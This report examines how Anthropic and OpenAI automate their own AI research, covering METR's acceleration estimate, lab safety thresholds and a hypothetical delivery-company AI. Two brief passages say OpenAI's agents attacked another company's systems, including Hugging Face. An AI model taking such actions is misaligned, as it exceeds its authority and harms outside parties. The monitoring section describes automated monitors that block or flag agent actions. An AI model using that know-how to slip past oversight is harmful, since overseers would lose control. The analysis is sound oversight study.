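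The Act also requires a new assessment when a system changes after its initial one, if the provider hadn't planned for the change and it affects whether the system meets the rules or alters its purpose. Changes that a learning system makes after its release are exempt if the provider described them in advance. But the provider can't describe a design that a managing AI has yet to invent for itself, so each major redesign would probably need a new assessment. This would slow the loop and give people time to study the change. For critical infrastructure, however, providers normally carry out the assessment themselves, so it can be only as good as their ability to check the AI's work.

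These duties don't apply yet. According to the *National Law Review*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the critical-infrastructure systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as lifts and machinery, that already have their own safety laws.

The ability to stop an AI is the easiest of these requirements to write into law, but it is of little use if operators don't notice that something is wrong. An attack on another company's systems had been over for about a week when OpenAI discovered, in July 2026, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

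Sumner could halt the AI workflows in the Bun project at any time, and until he merged the code he could have discarded all of it. Gergely reports that Fable was unavailable for a while after the American government restricted its export. Bun kept running during that time because the finished program doesn't depend on the AI that wrote it.

The delivery company's AI makes new decisions every hour, so switching it off would leave the vans without schedules unless people or an older program could take over. The company could test whether they can by running one depot without the AI for a week each year. Some parcels would arrive late, but the company's engineers would get a little of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.

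## Anthropic and OpenAI automating their own research

In the Bun project, one engineer directed up to 64 copies of Claude for eleven days. Anthropic now has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Some of that work goes into the next Claude, which can then take over more of the work. OpenAI is automating its research too, and at both companies AI helps run and rebuild the organisation that produces it.

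This feedback loop is more complete than the delivery AI's. Research at these companies is supposed to produce a more capable AI, which can then do more of the research. A better fault-tracer helps the delivery AI improve its own code, but most of that AI's work is still delivering parcels.

The companies also began with general models. Claude could write, program and discuss science before Anthropic gave it any research to do. The delivery AI has to get from scheduling vans to original AI research, which neither company's models had to do. The companies' experience is good evidence of how fast a self-improvement loop runs once an AI is broadly capable, but it doesn't show that a special-purpose AI can become broadly capable.

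### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives figures for code and for an experiment in speeding up training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, adds an index of how much of the research is done by AI. That month, OpenAI announced it had built what it calls an "automated research intern".

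| Measure | What it counts | Result | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code | Share of lines added to the company's main code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, from its own records |
| Anthropic: research that Claude "leads" | Share of AI research work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction and a person supervises | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models, from internal records |
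| Anthropic: training code | How much faster Claude makes the code that trains a small AI | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Anthropic, by timing the code |
| OpenAI: research intern | Whether AI can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, under human direction | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |

The 80 per cent figure is probably a little low, since Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more by including scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value. For example, the Bun translation added about a million lines to a program that was meant to behave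 as it had before.

The research index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into service without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development has reached AL3 or higher, and none has reached AL5.

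Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI rate work done by AI. If the rater overstated Claude's role in both February and August, the index would still show a real rise. But if employees wrote more about Claude's part in their work, the index could rise even if Claude's role had not changed.

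thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The first and last readings alone can't support much of a forecast. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent the following February, while an S-shaped curve through the same two readings reaches about 92 per cent. The last tasks Claude takes over may also be the hardest, in which case neither projection would hold.

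OpenAI's intern is less independent than its name might suggest. According to a September 2026 report by Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. That share excludes failed tasks, so if 70 tasks in 100 succeeded, for instance, the agents would have finished fewer than 35 without help. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for this, since it has the intern working under human direction.

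OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

### A 52-fold gain and a 100-day project

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and eleven months later Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

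These figures measure how fast the finished code runs. Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up in real training, because the result depends on how much waste the starting code contains. The code a company uses to train its main models usually contains far less waste, and AlphaEvolve's published reduction in Gemini's training time was 1 per cent.

Even a 52-fold speedup of real training code might barely shorten a research project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of them for training runs. People spend the other 90 choosing what to test, preparing data, waiting for computers and working out what the results mean. If the training code runs 3 times as fast, the runs take 3.3 days and the project takes 93.3. If it runs 52 times as fast, the runs take less than five hours, but the project still takes 90.2 days, so it is only 1.11 times as fast as before. About two-thirds of that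 saving comes from the first threefold speedup.

| Share of the project spent on training runs | Days needed at 3 times the speed | Days needed at 52 times the speed | Overall speed-up at 52 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3 | 90.2 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 66.7 | 51.0 | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 40.0 | 11.7 | 8.5 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A 52-fold speedup has to cover about 51 per cent of the project to double the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and employees who work with Claude come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

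Real researchers would change the project. If a training run took minutes instead of a day, they might try fifty variations where they had planned to try one, and part of the gain would be a better result rather than an earlier one. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 repairs that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says people would not otherwise have done work of this kind, so it gained the repairs but didn't save anyone four years of work.

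Employees' estimates have the same weakness. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, informal Slack polls about the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12. METR, the non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Even if the 12-fold gain is real, applying it to 55 per cent of the work would only double the overall pace.

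### Twice the pace

METR has measured that overall pace directly. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

They relied partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Overall, it judges that progress on well-specified tasks is now around twice as fast as it was from March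 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. thezvi reports the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, so the difference doesn't show that the speed-up grew between the two estimates.

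The card and METR's assessment conflict less than they seem to. Suppose progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. If the effects of AI and the other causes add together, AI alone raises the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, which is a large change but less than a doubling.

The size of the change surprised close observers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August public risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

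Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its work, though it depends on AI companies for access to their models. It is a careful group, but its public conclusion has a wide uncertainty range and is missing much of the reasoning behind it.

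The index may also overstate or understate the pace of progress. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved most at those tasks. The period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further, which would make the estimate too low for the coming year.

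A doubled pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. Suppose the index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19. The rise could come from one lasting change, such as the arrival of agents that can work for hours, and the index would then keep gaining 19 points a year. If the loop were feeding on itself, the yearly gain would grow to 25 points and then 35. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The result also doesn't show that the loop meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

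OpenAI's data show less sign of a change. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat. His essay appeared in September, two months before METR's assessment, which concerns a different company. Both readings could be right, because a model can get much better at tasks with a clear score while making little progress on research problems without one.

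### Who chooses the problem

Sceptics argue that people still make every choice that matters, such as what to study, which results to believe and when to give up on an idea. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, records the opinion that using AI in research is "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Compilers, for example, have sped up AI research for decades without being considered researchers.

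The companies' statements support part of this. OpenAI wrote in September that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing engineering and research goals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

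Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

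The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents could therefore try an idea, see whether the score rose and try another, much as AlphaEvolve does. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which matters because Anthropic would want to use such a method on its strongest systems.

The second experiment came from outside the companies. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

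Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. Still, the sceptics would predict this contrast with the first experiment. The agents could carry out research competently, but the work they produced without a score to guide them didn't satisfy the people who knew the problem best.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement separately. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Various models saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

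Those were moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the comparison favours the model. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model with that record would be useful for a second opinion. To replace the researcher, it would also have to tell the two kinds of moment apart, which the experiment didn't test.

Anthropic replies to the sceptics that research depends less on brilliant choices than people think. It says that ideas that change the field come years apart, and that between them researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI announced its research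 intern the same month.

The sceptics are mostly right that people remain in charge, but research could still become much faster. If people spend 5 per cent of a project's time setting its direction, AI could make the project at most 20 times as fast by doing everything else instantly. At that speed, people would still make every important choice, but they would have to make 20 times as many a year and would learn about each problem mainly from what the AI told them. The delivery company's engineers are in roughly the same position once they begin to read summaries.

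### Twenty-five researchers on an intelligence explosion

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025, just before the speed-up that METR measured. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

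Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would speed up all the other risks. Seventeen worried that rules, institutions and people's understanding would fall behind. Seventeen also described much the same path, in which AI begins as a coding assistant, takes over parts of a research project and finally runs whole projects alone.

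They disagreed about what happens after that. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas.

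Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to companies' need to impress investors. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split is also partly due to self-selection, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at these companies.

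Of the 20 interviewees with a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected them to release it. (The paper's abstract gives a different count, with 17 of 25 expecting such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.) The prediction that companies would keep these systems internal has held up well. A year later, METR's estimate of the speed-up depended partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic could use.

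The interviews can't establish how likely an intelligence explosion is. The sample wasn't random, and ten of the 25 people were found through recommendations and professional contacts. Field devised the categories alone and used Claude to sort people's positions for the charts. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave and for a suggestion from a researcher at a non-profit, who said the best evidence would come from measuring the speed-up directly inside the leading companies. METR's assessment is an early attempt to do this.

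### Fifty cases a week

People at Anthropic still direct the research, but they can see little of what the agents do. An automatic monitor examines every action on the main platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

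People therefore see roughly one in 2,000 of the flagged records and rely on the monitors to select the right ones. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor rarely detects it. Anthropic could distinguish between these possibilities by planting bad actions and counting how many the monitor stops, much as researchers did with bugs in translated programs.

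Many Anthropic employees think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, including in how easily another engineer can understand and build on it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its chatbot site, although expert engineers had missed them all. As human review declines, fewer people will be looking for the bugs that the reviewer misses.

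One employee described days when everything works well and others when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A single remark doesn't show that a company has lost track of its own work, but this one fits the delivery company's engineers in the later stages of the scenario, and it comes from someone who works alongside the people who built the AI.

Anthropic also reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, or about 12 per cent of what AI-led research used. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than computers.

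### What happens at a threshold

Both companies have written rules for when AI speeds up AI research too much. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic had not agreed by the time the assessment appeared. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

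METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a survey with a small sample and rather coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it, which is what METR found that autumn.

Crossing the threshold would not necessarily halt development. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In June Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the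 same, but no system for verifying that exists yet.

It has also promised to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to check its safety practices and report incidents. This arrangement is separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier. The evaluators would make a crossing harder to hide, but the company would still decide how to respond to their findings.

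OpenAI's rule is stricter as written but takes effect much later. Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A doubling of research speed, which METR estimates Anthropic has reached, would fall well short of that fivefold speedup. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the threshold may change.

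OpenAI publicly warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic's removal of METR's most useful evidence shows how hard sharing is when the same information would help competitors go faster.

One of the people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the more precisely a company defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. "Dramatic acceleration" is close to what people fear, but they can disagree about whether it has happened. A fivefold gain that lasts several months is easier to recognise, but by the time anyone can confirm it, the company has had several months of research at five times the old speed.

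Neither policy would cover the delivery company. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and the self-improvement threshold in each concerns the development of AI, not of road networks. If the delivery company rented its scheduling AI from Anthropic, Anthropic's rules would apply to the underlying model but not to the fault-tracer and route planners the AI had built around it. Every month, that software could double the speed at which it finds faults, including its own, without crossing any threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI, as long as what it learned stayed inside the parcel network.
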